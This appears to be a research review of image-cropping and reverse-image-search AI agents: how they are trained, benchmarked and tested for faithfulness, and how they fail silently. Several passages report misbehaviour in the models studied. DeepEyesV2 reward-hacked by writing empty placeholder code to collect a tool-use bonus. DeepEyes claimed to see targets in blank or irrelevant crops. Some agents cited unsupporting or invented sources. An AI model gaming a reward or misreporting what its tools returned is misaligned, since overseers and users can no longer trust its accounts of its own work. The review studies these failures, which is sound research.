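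This is partly because o3 hardly used region search. It followed 18 of its 627 enlargements (3%) with an image search, compared with 34 of 134 (25%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 usually enlarged a region just to see it better. When a picture contained text, both models tended to read the text and search for it in words, which is sensible for a legible sign because a typed name is a more precise query than a picture of it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how o3 chose its tools in 2025 than of what region search can do for a model that uses it well.

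Some questions needed only a whole-image search, and o3 skipped that too. It answered 23 easy questions correctly when the researchers supplied whole-image results but incorrectly when it chose its own tools. The researchers inspected 10 of the incorrect runs and found that o3 had never run an image search in 9 of them, apparently because it treated the picture as already understood. One whole-image search at the start adds little overhead, and for these questions it would have been more useful than another crop.

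The benefit also depends on the model and the test. On MMSearch, an easier test with 171 picture questions, the region mechanism in *Glance-or-Gaze* raised the Qwen3 model's score by 7.6 points, or 13 questions. With the same mechanism, the Qwen2.5 model got one fewer question right. On LiveVQA, which asks about recent news, the Qwen2.5 model gained 2.3 points and the Qwen3 model lost 0.4.

The results were uneven partly because the models often picked the wrong region. Bai and colleagues found that even after full training, only 48.9% of the Qwen3 model's crops and 51.3% of the Qwen2.5 model's contained information relevant to the answer. In a manual check of 100 runs, however, 75% of the Qwen3 model's crops were judged appropriate for the question.

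Narayan and colleagues found that an agent can do better when it searches with cropped images less often. They trained their model on example conversations, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. During reinforcement learning, the share of questions on which the model searched with a crop fell by about 37 percentage points on one test and 35 on another, while its average score over six tests rose from 56.2% to 57.1%. By the researchers' account, the model had been cropping when it didn't need to. If the subject already fills the picture, cropping adds a step where the detector can fail and removes background that might have helped.

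### HR-MMSearch

Most tests of visual search use pictures with one obvious subject, so they are poor tests of cropping. Chng and colleagues built HR-MMSearch to provide a better one. It has 305 questions, each about a different 4K news photograph from Reuters, the Associated Press or CNBC. The photographs date from 2025, which makes it less likely that a model saw them in training. Each question concerns an object or piece of text that covers less than 5% of the picture.

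Objects within that limit can be fairly large. A 4K picture is 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high, so a square covering 5% of it is about 644 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the picture to 1,000 pixels wide, the square is still 168 pixels across, which is enough to recognise many objects. Cropping matters more for things well below the limit, such as a name on a distant sign.

The researchers sorted the questions by running Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each one eight times with tools. The model failed every time on 188 questions, which they labelled hard, and succeeded at least once on the other 117. Only 17 of the hard questions needed cropping, reverse image search and text search together. The test therefore covers several shorter combinations of tools more thoroughly than the full sequence.

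In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.9% on HR-MMSearch without tools and 48.5% with all three. GPT-5.2 rose from 24.9% to 48.2%. SenseNova-MARS-32B, which Chng and colleagues trained to use these tools, reached 54.4%. The gains are large, but they come from all three tools together, and the researchers did not report how much each contributed.

A smaller version of the agent, with 7 billion parameters, scored 29.8% on HR-MMSearch before reinforcement learning. Training on search questions alone raised this to 36.8%, and training on questions about fine visual detail alone raised it to 33.1%. Training on both raised it to 38.5%, so adding the visual detail questions to the search questions improved the score by 1.7 points.

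A comparison with an earlier agent, MMSearch-R1, suggests a larger role for cropping. MMSearch-R1 has the same number of parameters as the 7-billion-parameter SenseNova-MARS and can search with pictures and text, but it has no crop tool. It scored 53.8% on the ordinary MMSearch test, about 5 points behind SenseNova-MARS, and 20.3% on HR-MMSearch, about 18 points behind. We would expect this wider gap if cropping matters more for small subjects. But the two agents were also trained differently, and Narayan and colleagues note that MMSearch-R1 can call each search tool only once, which would hurt it on longer questions.

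An agent can also read a small detail correctly but leave it out of the search. In one failed run from *SenseSearch*, the question asked how much the number of ranked universities had grown "in this region". The picture contained the words "CHED Regional Office 1", which identify the region, and the agent repeated them in its reasoning. But it then searched for growth "in region" without naming the region, and answered with the 62.5% it found for an unnamed region. The correct figure was 34.21%.

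## Does training teach models to use a crop, or only to ask for one?

Developers mostly use reinforcement learning to try to correct mistakes such as leaving a detail out of a search. This method rewards a model for good results without showing it how to reach them. That is a particular problem for cropping, because a model can often work out the answer from the whole picture, and then it earns the same reward whether it studies the crop or ignores it.

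Tool use is faithful when the model's reasoning and answer agree with what the tool returned. This is separate from accuracy. A model can use a crop faithfully and still not answer the question, as when it crops the wrong part of a street and reports that the sign isn't in the crop. If it reports seeing the sign in a crop of bare wall, it is unfaithful even if its final answer is right.

### How reinforcement learning works with tools

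Most of the projects below use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts one question several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. It might crop the picture in one run, search the web in another and answer immediately in a third. A program scores each run, typically with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the choices from the better runs more likely and the choices from the worse runs less likely. The strength of this adjustment for run i, which earned reward Rᵢ, is its advantage:

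Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m) / s

Here m is the mean of the rewards in the group and s is their standard deviation. If 2 of 8 runs are correct, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct run has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong run has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight runs succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training.

Training adjusts the likelihood of everything the model wrote during a run, including its tool calls and its comments on the results. If the model misdescribes a crop but still answers correctly, training makes that misdescription more likely. Training discourages such misdescriptions only if they lead to wrong answers often enough to show up in the comparison between runs.

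Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MMSearch-R1*, used GRPO to teach a model with 7 billion parameters when to search. Their reward is:

reward = α × accuracy × k + (1 − α) × format

Accuracy is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if every turn follows the required form, and α sets the balance between the two. The search penalty k, a number between 0 and 1, applies whenever the model ran a search, so a correct answer found by searching gets a lower reward.

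Leaving format aside, suppose the model would be right with probability p₀ from memory and p₁ after searching. Searching gives a higher average reward only if k × p₁ > p₀. If k were 0.9, a model that would be right half the time from memory should search only if it would then be right more than about 56% of the time. If it has no chance of being right from memory, any chance of finding the answer makes searching worthwhile.

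Such a penalty works only if some training questions need a search and others don't. To sort them, Wu and colleagues trained a model on all their questions, then had it attempt each one eight times. They dropped the questions it always failed and labelled a question search-free if the model ever answered it correctly without searching. The final set had about 3,400 questions that required a search and 1,600 that didn't. The resulting model performed about as well as a 32-billion-parameter model that followed a fixed search routine, and it ran over 30% fewer searches.

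### Why DeepEyesV2 needed worked examples

Wu and colleagues trained their model without showing it any examples of good searches. This probably worked because their tools are easy to call. The model writes a fixed tag to search with the picture, or a query between two tags to search for text.

In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a model that crops and measures pictures by writing Python code and can also search the web. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-VL, the model's early code often failed to run. Failed code didn't help it answer correctly, and over time it stopped writing code and gave only a short line of reasoning followed by an answer.

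The researchers then added a bonus for using the tool, taken from DeepEyes, an earlier cropping model. At first the model wrote correct, runnable code. As training went on, it began to write exactly one block of code for every question, usually containing only placeholder comments, which do nothing when the code runs. The model had learned to write the minimum that counted as a tool call, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

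To solve this problem, they first trained the model to imitate worked examples. These came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 solving questions with the tools, and included only runs with correct answers and error-free code. They then used reinforcement learning on questions that the original model rarely got right without tools but could solve with them.

DeepEyesV2 scored 63.7% on MMSearch, compared with 53.8% for MMSearch-R1. On RealX-Bench, the researchers' own test, training helped more with finding facts than with seeing details. The original model, using text and image search, scored 19.9% on questions that are hard to search for, and DeepEyesV2 scored 28.9%. On questions about details that are hard to see, the score rose only from 17.1% to 19.5%.

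### Swapping the crop

These scores don't measure whether a model looks at the crops it asks for. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this directly on DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV, three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that their developers trained to crop.

The researchers used V*, the test of small details in crowded photographs. They let each model run until it asked for its first crop, then replaced the image that came back. Some replacements were crops centred on the target, the object in the question, and others were random crops that left it out. A judge model recorded whether the tested model reported seeing the target. Four people labelled a sample of responses, and the judge agreed with them on 95.6% of those that followed a replaced image.

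The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Denied a target that was there | Reported a target that was absent | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 55.2 |

DeepEyes got the same score as a model that always reports the target. It even reported the target in 98.0% of plain black images, and PixelReasoner did so in 95.1%.

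CodeV erred in the other direction, although its developers had rewarded it for cropping the right region. It usually reported that the target was not visible and requested another crop. Human labellers found that it tried again 76.2% of the time when its first crop had missed the target. But it reported the target missing nearly as often when the target was in plain view, so its retries are poor evidence that it examined the crop.

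DeepEyes often made no use of the crop because it had already answered. In 88.0% of questions, it stated or implied an answer before it received the crop, and its final answer matched the early one 95.2% of the time. When asked the colour of a cart, for example, it wrote that the cart was green, chose "green" from the options, and only then called the tool to enlarge the picture. This explanation does not fit the other two models, since PixelReasoner gave an early answer on only 21.8% of questions and CodeV on 8.2%.

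Taking the crop tool away made little difference to any of the three models. On V* and on HR-Bench, a test with high-resolution pictures in 4K and 8K versions, the tool's effect ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 3.0. Zhao and colleagues write that all three models called the tool on more than 94% of questions, but their detailed results show PixelReasoner calling it on 76% of questions on V* and 41% on the 8K pictures. Its gains may therefore be small partly because it often didn't request a crop. DeepEyes requested one on almost every question, so missing requests can't explain why the tool made little difference to it.

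### How DeepEyes changed during training

Zhao and colleagues retrained DeepEyes with its released code and tested it every ten steps. Early in training, the model reported the target in 51.7% of crops that didn't contain it and said it was absent from 24.6% of crops that did. When training ended at 80 steps, the model reported the target in every crop, including those that didn't contain it.

Although the model practised with the tool throughout training, its accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. With the tool, it scored 85.5% after training.

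The researchers hypothesize that the training questions caused this, because many of them don't require a crop. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time if it ignores the crop and 82% if it reads it. Reading the crop then raises the average reward by only 0.02, which is hard to detect among the random differences between a handful of runs. If the figures were 20% and 80%, the runs that read the crop would clearly score higher. As the model gets better at seeing the whole picture, more of its training questions become like the first example, so reading the crop earns it less extra reward.

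Two other things may have contributed. The bonus for tool use rewarded DeepEyes for requesting crops even when it no longer needed them. Also, human labellers found the target in about two thirds of the first crops that DeepEyes chose itself, so reporting that a crop showed the target was usually correct anyway.

### Training on questions that need a crop

If the hypothesis is right, better questions should produce a more faithful model. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept a training question only if:

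accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ

The threshold δ is positive and sets how much the crop must help. The software estimates the two accuracies by having the current model answer the question several times from the whole picture alone and several times with the correct crop added. If the model gets 2 of 8 right without the crop and 7 of 8 with it, the difference is 0.625 and the question is a good candidate. If the model later gets 7 of 8 right both ways, the difference is zero and the software drops the question. During training itself, the model receives only the picture and the question, so it still has to find the right region.

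Wu and colleagues sorted their search questions on a similar principle, but only once, before the main training. Zhao and colleagues repeated the check throughout training, and about 23% of the questions they checked passed.

The check requires knowing where the target is, so the researchers built 13,000 new questions around objects that other software had located. Each object was at most 64 pixels wide and 64 pixels high. For some questions, the researchers blurred or covered the target, and the correct response was that the answer could not be determined.

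They also added a small reward for answering correctly without a crop on questions the model could already answer reliably. A model that always crops may get little practice at answering directly, and its accuracy without a crop would then understate what it can see. But used alone, this reward can teach the model to stop cropping. Without the selection rule, the model cropped in fewer than 1% of its training runs by step 24. With both the rule and the reward, it was still cropping in 88.8% of runs at the end.

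The finished model, FaithTwI, correctly recognised whether the target was present in 94.5% of the swapped crops. It scored 90.1% on V*, up from 78.5% for the original Qwen2.5-VL, and 77.3% on the 8K version of HR-Bench, up from 67.9%. Without the crop tool, its 8K score fell to 71.5%, so the tool added 5.8 points. For the three earlier models, the tool added at most 1.4 points on the same pictures.

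It is less clear that the selection rule made the model faithful. The researchers trained several versions with one or more parts missing and repeated the crop swap on V*:

| Version of FaithTwI | Denied a target that was there | Reported a target that was absent | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |
| No selection rule, no reward for direct answers | 8.9 | 7.4 | 91.9 |
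| No unanswerable questions | 13.3 | 3.7 | 91.5 |
| No worked examples | 0.0 | 96.3 | 51.9 |

Removing both the selection rule and the reward lowered the score by only 2.6 points. But that version still trained on the new questions about tiny objects, so it doesn't show what happens when most questions are easy. The researchers also trained a version on the old DeepEyes questions, but it almost stopped cropping, which left little to examine.

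The worked examples made a much larger difference, though there were only 1,000 of them. In each example with a crop, the reasoning first describes what the crop shows and states whether the target is visible. In some, the first crop misses the target and the model crops elsewhere. Without these examples, the model reported targets that were absent almost as often as DeepEyes did, even though it had trained on questions chosen because a crop helps. CodeV had 333,000 worked examples and still failed the test, so the content of the examples probably matters more than their number.

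The improvement in accuracy more likely came from the selection rule. Without the rule and the reward, the 8K score was 71.9%, 5.4 points below the full method.

### VisualNeedle

Stronger models gave a different result on *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), a test of 300 questions about crowded scenes such as street views, bookcases and maps. In 99% of the questions, the target covers no more than 1% of the picture. None of the nine models tested scored above 18% without cropping. With a crop tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 56.0% and GPT-5.4 reached 31.2%.

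The researchers then let the models choose their crops as usual but changed the images that came back. This table gives accuracy in per cent.

| What the model received | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The crop it asked for | 31.2 | 56.0 |
| A random part of the picture | 23.7 | 25.7 |
| The crop as a coarse mosaic | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| The crop, heavily blurred | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| A random part without the target | 10.3 | 13.3 |
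| A black image | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| No crop tool at all | 14.3 | 16.3 |

With black images, both models scored lower than they did with no tool. Blurred crops also removed the gain from the tool, and they look much more ordinary than black images, so confusion at a strange input probably doesn't fully explain the loss.

Random crops preserved 9.3 points of each model's gain, over half of it for GPT-5.4 and about a quarter for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of this was probably luck, because some random crops happen to include the target. When the random crops had to exclude the target, the gain disappeared. GPT-5.4 normally requests about 11 crops per question, so it has many chances to get one that includes the target.

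Both models depend on what is in their crops, but they differ in how well they turn a crop into an answer. At least one crop contained the whole target in 77.0% of GPT-5.4's runs and 77.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro answered far more questions correctly. After its first crop containing the whole target, GPT-5.4 requested nearly ten more crops on average. Some of these were surely useful, because a crop of a quarter of the picture can contain a tiny sign that is still too small to read.

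### Why the two studies disagree

How much ignoring crops hurts a model's score depends largely on how difficult the questions are. Chen and colleagues also ran the black-image test on V*, where all nine models still scored between 75.9% and 87.4%. A model can evidently answer most V* questions without a usable crop, but ignoring crops on VisualNeedle lowers its score severely. GPT-5.4 still dropped from 97.4% to 75.9% on V* when its crops were black, which suggests that it was using them there too.

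Difficulty is not the whole explanation, because DeepEyes showed no sign of benefiting from its crops on hard questions. On VisualNeedle, it scored 9.0% without its crop tool and 7.7% with it, a difference of only four questions. ACTIVE-o3, another small model with special training in choosing regions, rose from 6.0% to 8.3%. Small models also have trouble finding such tiny targets, so unfaithfulness alone doesn't explain these low scores.

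Larger models don't necessarily use cropping well either. Qwen3-VL-235B, which has over 30 times as many parameters as DeepEyes, gained only 3.1 points from cropping. It requested fewer than two crops per question and usually stopped before any of them contained the target.

The studies also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues checked what a model wrote immediately after its first crop, while Chen and colleagues checked its final answer. If GPT-5.4 received a black image, described a red sign in it and then gave a wrong answer, Chen and colleagues would count the run as evidence that the model needed the crop, while Zhao and colleagues would count it as unfaithful. We know that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro need their crops, but not how often they report things that aren't in them, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test either model.

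### How much of the improvement comes from the tool?

A model that scores higher after training with a crop tool may have become better at cropping, or it may have become better at seeing in general. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the two in February 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with a crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had some. They tested both at regular intervals on six sets of questions, with the tool and without it, and used this identity:

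change with the tool = change without the tool + change in the tool's advantage

Suppose training raises a model's score from 50% to 65% with the tool and from 48% to 61% without it. The tool's advantage has grown from 2 points to 4. Of the 15-point improvement with the tool, 13 points came from the model itself and 2 from better use of the tool.

Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over all of training. The tool's share was 30% for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. These shares count decreases the same as increases. Qwen3-VL's advantage from the tool shrank, because the model improved faster without the tool than with it.

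They also trained both models on the same questions without a tool. When tested without a tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool. For Qwen3-VL, the scores were 67.8% and 68.1%. So practice at cropping did almost nothing for the models' ability to see a whole picture. DeepEyes's improvement without its tool may also have come from practising on the questions.

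The tool's advantage is gain minus harm. Gain is the share of questions that a model gets right only when it has the tool, and harm is the share that it gets right only when it doesn't. A tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. Before training, adding a description of the crop tool to the prompt while forbidding its use lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 5.8 points and Qwen3-VL's by 13.0.

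Training steadily reduced the harm from cropping in both models. The benefit rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, and it declined in Qwen3-VL. This was partly because the models got more questions right without the tool, which left fewer for it to fix. But they also improved little at using crops to solve the remaining questions. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool rather than master it.

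The researchers then examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool, both before and after training, and still failed with the tool available. Failing to ask for a crop was a bigger problem for this model than misreading one. It never cropped in 271 of the questions, and the researchers judged that it should have in 82 of the 100 they inspected. Among the 99 questions where it did crop, it chose the wrong region in 52. In another 37, the crop contained enough evidence but the model still answered incorrectly, and in the other 10, the target was too hard to make out even when enlarged.

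DeepEyes, by contrast, always asked for a crop. The reward may explain much of the difference, because Ma and colleagues rewarded only correct answers in their main experiment. When they added a bonus of 0.1 for runs that both used the tool and ended correctly, Qwen2.5-VL cropped much more often. The extra cropping corrected more of its wrong answers, but it also made more answers wrong that had been right without a crop.

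When a crop turned a wrong answer into a right one, the model had usually used it as a person would. Two PhD students and Gemini 3 Pro reviewed 269 such cases and agreed that this was true of 93.0% of Qwen3-VL's and 63.4% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Qwen3-VL had earlier training with the tool, which probably helped, but it is also the newer and stronger model.

The balance of corrections to new errors looks better for the leading models on VisualNeedle, where the questions require a crop. The tool corrected 129 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and made 15 correct ones wrong. For GPT-5.4, it corrected 75 and made 20 wrong.

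### When a good crop misleads

A model can crop a relevant region, read it correctly and still get the question wrong. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that asks a model what drivers in a street photograph are prohibited from doing. With only the whole picture, the model correctly answered "speeding". When the researchers kept the whole picture and added a crop of a sign reading "SLOW DOWN", it answered "slow down", which is what drivers should do. Since the model hadn't lost any context, the large, legible words apparently led it away from the question.

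In other cases, cropping loses context that the model needs. Two separate close-ups can't show whether a pushchair is to the left or right of a person in orange, so the LookWise software draws one box around both. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that tight boxes can lose the surroundings when objects are very far apart. They give this as a reason why LookWise scores lower on V* than ZoomEye (86.4% against 89.0%), a slower method that searches the picture piece by piece.

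LookWise tries to avoid unnecessary crops without any training. The model first answers from the whole picture, and the software averages the probabilities that the model gave to the words, or pieces of words, in its answer:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

If an answer has two pieces with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, the confidence is their average, 0.75. When the confidence falls below a threshold, the software crops the relevant region and has the model answer again with both the original image and the crop. Otherwise, the software keeps the first answer.

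On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs that also require general knowledge, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 71.4% with no crops, 72.0% when the software always cropped, and 73.1% when it cropped selectively. Selective cropping also halved the running time, because only about a third of the questions needed a second look.

The improvement over always cropping is fragile. The 73.1% comes from the best of three thresholds that the researchers tried on the same test. With a threshold of 0.96 for every test, the score was 72.2%. On V*, selective cropping beat always cropping by half a percentage point, which is one question out of 191. Misleading crops occur, but they seem uncommon on these tests. A confidence threshold can also leave errors in place, because if the model is confident about a detail it has misread, the software never makes the crop that could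 correct it.

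## How does an agent go wrong after the search has returned a match?

An agent has to draw several inferences to turn reverse image search results into an answer, and it can get any of them wrong even if the search engine worked correctly.

### From a match to an answer

Suppose someone photographs a small roadside chapel and asks how old it is. One search result shows a similar chapel, and the page it links to contains the year 1742. An agent that answers "1742" is relying on five things:

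- The result shows the same picture, or at least the same chapel, and not a look-alike.
- The agent has identified the right entity. The page might name two chapels in the same village.
- The page is reliable. Its author may have copied a mistake from an old guidebook, or an attacker may have planted the page.
- The page supports the claim. 1742 might be the year the parish began, with the chapel coming later.
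- The claim fits the original photograph. If the walls in it are concrete, this is probably a replacement for the chapel of 1742.

If each step succeeds with probability pᵢ once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain holds with probability:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose an agent picks the right chapel 80% of the time, chooses a reliable page 90% of the time and reads the page correctly 95% of the time. If these steps are independent, all three succeed about 68% of the time (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95). For five independent steps to all succeed 90% of the time, each would need to succeed about 98% of the time.

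In practice the steps are probably not independent, because a well-documented building is easier at every step. With the same three success rates, all three steps would succeed 80% of the time if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and 65% if they never overlapped. The 68% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore near the low end of that range.

The formula gives the chance that every step in the chain is sound, which differs from the chance that the answer is correct. An agent can read about the wrong chapel and still give the right year, because the two buildings happen to be the same age or because it learned the year in training.

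Agents often misread good results, at least when they use small models. In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) retrained the MMSearch-R1 agent with a different prompt and examined its text searches. Even when the agent wrote a good query and received at least one useful result, it answered wrongly 33.8% of the time. GPT-5, which had the correct answers, judged which queries were good and which results were useful.

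Wrong answers also tend to come from longer runs. On MMSearch-Plus, the agent that Guo and colleagues trained took an average of 37.3 turns when it was right and 87.7 when it was wrong. More turns give an agent more chances to make a mistake, but hard questions also take more turns, so difficulty may explain both the longer runs and the wrong answers.

### Wrong songwriter, wrong song

*SimpleSearch-VL* includes two runs that failed at different points. In one, the picture only loosely hinted at songwriting, and reverse image search returned generic pages about songwriting. The agent then ran a text search, found that Taylor Swift had entered the Songwriters Hall of Fame, and gave Swift as the answer. The pages it found agreed with one another, but they were about the wrong songwriter. The correct answer was Ben Peters.

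In the other run, the agent identified the right person but answered the question incorrectly. A sticker in the picture led it to the musician Dan Reeder, and it found the track lists of two releases, *Smithereens* and *little bitty songs*. It had to name the song that appears on both, but it chose "Gin Tonic" instead of the correct answer, "Fun Campfire Song". A better image search would not have helped, because the agent already had both lists and only needed to compare them.

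### Ten pages can be one source

An agent may guard against an unreliable page by finding a second one that agrees with it, but this helps only if the second page has a different origin. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by Tencent. All had already passed an automatic check for correctness. In 85 of them (33.2%), the assistant cited several pages that lacked independent origins. In another 32 (12.5%), it found conflicting evidence but did not mention the conflict.

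Yuanbao was searching for text, but image searches carry the same risk. Websites that republish a photograph often copy its caption too, so ten exact matches may all repeat one person's claim about what the photograph shows.

### Six kinds of silent failure

A wrong step is hard to notice when the final answer looks reasonable. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (Wu, Gao and Yang, 2026) calls such errors silent failures and sorts them into six types. The examples in this table are invented and continue the chapel question.

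| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modality shortcut | The agent answers without making enough use of the picture | It notices only that the building is a chapel and gives the age of a famous one |
| Phantom grounding | It cites a page it retrieved, but the page does not support the claim | It cites a parish page for the year 1742, but the page lists only service times |
| Wrong evidence, right answer | The answer is correct, but some evidence or reasoning behind it is false | It correctly answers 1742 after mistaking a page about another chapel of the same age for a page about this one |
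| Over-retrieval laundering | It runs redundant searches that do not support its answer, then answers from memory | Six searches turn up no date, and it answers 1742 as though they had |
| Cross-modal contradiction | It follows text from the results that conflicts with the picture | It gives the age of a wooden chapel, but the photograph shows a stone one |
| Provenance hallucination | It invents a source, date or address that no tool returned | It cites an entry in a heritage register that appeared in none of its results |

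A run can contain several of these errors. Phantom grounding is like unfaithful reading of crops, except that the agent misreports a web page instead of part of a picture.

In experiments published in July 2026, the researchers gave four models the same 200 questions from MMSearch-Plus, for 800 runs of up to 10 tool calls each. A language model judge received the question, the picture, the correct answer and the full trajectory, and recorded whether the final answer was correct and which failures had occurred.

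The researchers compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure, the true correctness rate. An answer counts towards this rate only if it is correct and the judge found none of the six failures in the run. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Runs that reached an answer | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, answered runs | True correctness rate, answered runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62 | 39.0 | 61.3 | 54.0 |
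| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 20.0 | 22.9 | 22.3 |

The last two columns leave out runs in which the model refused, crashed or used up its tool calls without answering. This matters most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used up its calls in 38% of runs. It gave 67 correct answers with no recorded failure, or 54.0% of the 124 questions it answered but 33.5% of the 200 it received.

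The gap between accuracy and the stricter rate comes from only 16 of the 207 correct answers, whose runs had a recorded failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave nine of these answers, which account for its 7.3-point gap, and the other three models gave seven between them. Wu, Gao and Yang conclude that stronger models do not necessarily eliminate silent failures. That may be true, but nine runs are too few to establish a trend, and a model that gives more correct answers also has more in which a judge could find a failure.

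The models tended to fail in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mostly cited pages that did not support their claims or followed text that contradicted the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rates of both errors but the highest rate of modality shortcuts. It often recognised the picture and answered without running a reverse image search, which is efficient but leaves any mistaken recognition unchecked.

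Newer models are more accurate on the same benchmark. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on MMSearch-Plus with its own set of tools. Claude Opus 5 scored 61.4%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 58.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.6%. These scores measure only the final answers, so we don't know how many correct answers came from sound runs.

### What reverse image search changed

Wu, Gao and Yang also repeated their experiment without reverse image search and kept everything else the same. The lower four rows of this table give the change in each type of failure after adding the tool, in percentage points of answered runs.

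| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool (%) | 19.6 | 12.7 | 56.5 | 8.6 |
| Accuracy with the tool (%) | 36.0 | 31.6 | 61.3 | 22.5 |
| Change in accuracy | +16.5 | +18.9 | +4.8 | +13.9 |
| Modality shortcut | −10.1 | −6.5 | −0.3 | −23.2 |
| Over-retrieval laundering | −35.4 | −15.6 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Phantom grounding | +1.8 | +16.6 | −2.0 | +18.9 |
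| Cross-modal contradiction | +9.1 | +8.3 | −2.0 | +13.5 |

(GPT-4o's accuracy with the tool is 22.5% here and 22.9% in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference.)

Reverse image search raised accuracy by 13.9 to 18.9 points for three of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 4.8 points, because it could often name the subject before making any tool call. This fits the earlier algebra, in which a search adds little if the model already recognises the subject.

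For the three models that gained most, the tool also changed the kinds of mistakes they made. They ignored the picture less often and ran fewer pointless searches, but they more often cited pages that did not support their claims and gave answers that conflicted with the picture. A likely reason is that a model without the tool rarely finds a relevant page, so it guesses or keeps searching. With the tool, it has a match but sometimes concludes more from it than the match supports. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, though, unsupported citations increased by only 1.8 points, which is two or three answers.

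Most of these misread matches led to wrong answers, so ordinary accuracy already counts them as errors. An increase of 16.6 points means that Gemini 2.5 Pro made unsupported citations in at least 22 of its 133 answers. But only 4 of its 42 correct answers came from runs with any recorded failure, so its true correctness rate is just 3 points below its accuracy.

The percentages also depend on which runs reached an answer. If the tool helped a model attempt harder questions, some of the new errors would come from the difficulty of those questions rather than from worse handling of evidence.

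### How far the judges agreed

All these failure rates depend on the judgement of one language model. To check it, the researchers had two other models judge the same 100 runs, one from the same family as the original judge and one from a different family. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

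| Verdict | κ, same family | κ, different family | Observed agreement, different family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 0.916 | 0.817 | 98% |
| Modality shortcut | 0.260 | 0.031 | 25% |
| Phantom grounding | 0.620 | 0.260 | 75% |
| Over-retrieval laundering | 0.565 | 0.301 | 66% |
| Cross-modal contradiction | 0.513 | 0.467 | 79% |
| Provenance hallucination | 0.322 | 0.322 | 96% |
| Wrong evidence, right answer | – | – | 99% |

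The accuracy gains from reverse image search are fairly secure because the judges agreed well on whether an answer was correct. They agreed poorly on some of the failures, such as modality shortcuts, where the judge from a different model family gave the same verdict in only a quarter of cases. The claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro fails mainly by taking such shortcuts depends heavily on which model does the judging. The increase in contradictions with the picture has better support than the increase in unsupported citations.

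The two judges gave the same verdict on provenance hallucination 96% of the time, but this figure can be misleading because they rarely reported the failure. The kappa of 0.322 implies that chance alone would have produced about 94% agreement.

The same arithmetic raises a problem for the true correctness rate. The 98% agreement and kappa of 0.817 on correctness imply that only about 6 of the 100 sampled answers were correct. The gap between accuracy and this stricter rate depends entirely on failures in runs with correct answers, and the check covered very few such runs. The researchers also did not report a comparison with human judges.

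### Checking the match before using it

The reverse search tool in *SimpleSearch-VL* returns a thumbnail with each title and page address. The results also include an instruction for the agent to compare the thumbnails with the region it searched and to distrust any result that doesn't match.

The agent also learned this habit from worked examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the reasoning in those examples so that the agent compared each thumbnail with the original image before relying on the page, but left the tool calls unchanged. The researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the rewritten examples and another on the originals, then tested both on four sets of questions. The average score was 64.4% with the rewritten examples and 61.0% with the originals. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 69.8% and 64.9%.

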